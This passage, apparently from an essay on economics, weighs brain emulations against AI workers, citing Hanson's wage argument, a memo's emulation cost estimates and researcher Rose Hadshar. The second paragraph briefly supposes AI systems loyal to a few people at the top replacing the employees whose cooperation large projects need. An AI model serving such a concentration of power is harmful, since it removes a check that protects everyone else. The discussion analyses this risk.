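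If AI already did most work, Hanson's reasoning about wages would count against ems, because competition would hold wages down to the cost of running an AI. The memo estimates that the first ems would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, so hardly anyone would hire one as a bookkeeper or a lawyer. Ems would have to become cheaper than AI, not just cheaper than humans, before employers made billions of copies of anyone. Otherwise, the thousand originals would never make their enormous relative gain, because the copied workers would be AI systems, which aren't copies of any particular person.

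Most people would still lose their wages and depend on savings, insurance or public support. Builders would also still compete with each other. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, told the podcast host Qureshi that some companies could effectively become 10 or 100 times larger while others stayed the same size. In those larger companies, AI systems loyal to a few people at the top might replace the employees whose cooperation every large project now needs. A workforce of emulations might at least include copies of people who objected.

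The group that led in AI would also be well placed to build the first ems. AI could trace the wiring in brain images and design the experiments, which would leave mainly the physical work of preparing and scanning tissue. But by then the group's lead would come from AI, and ems would add little to it unless some customers wanted human minds for their own sake.
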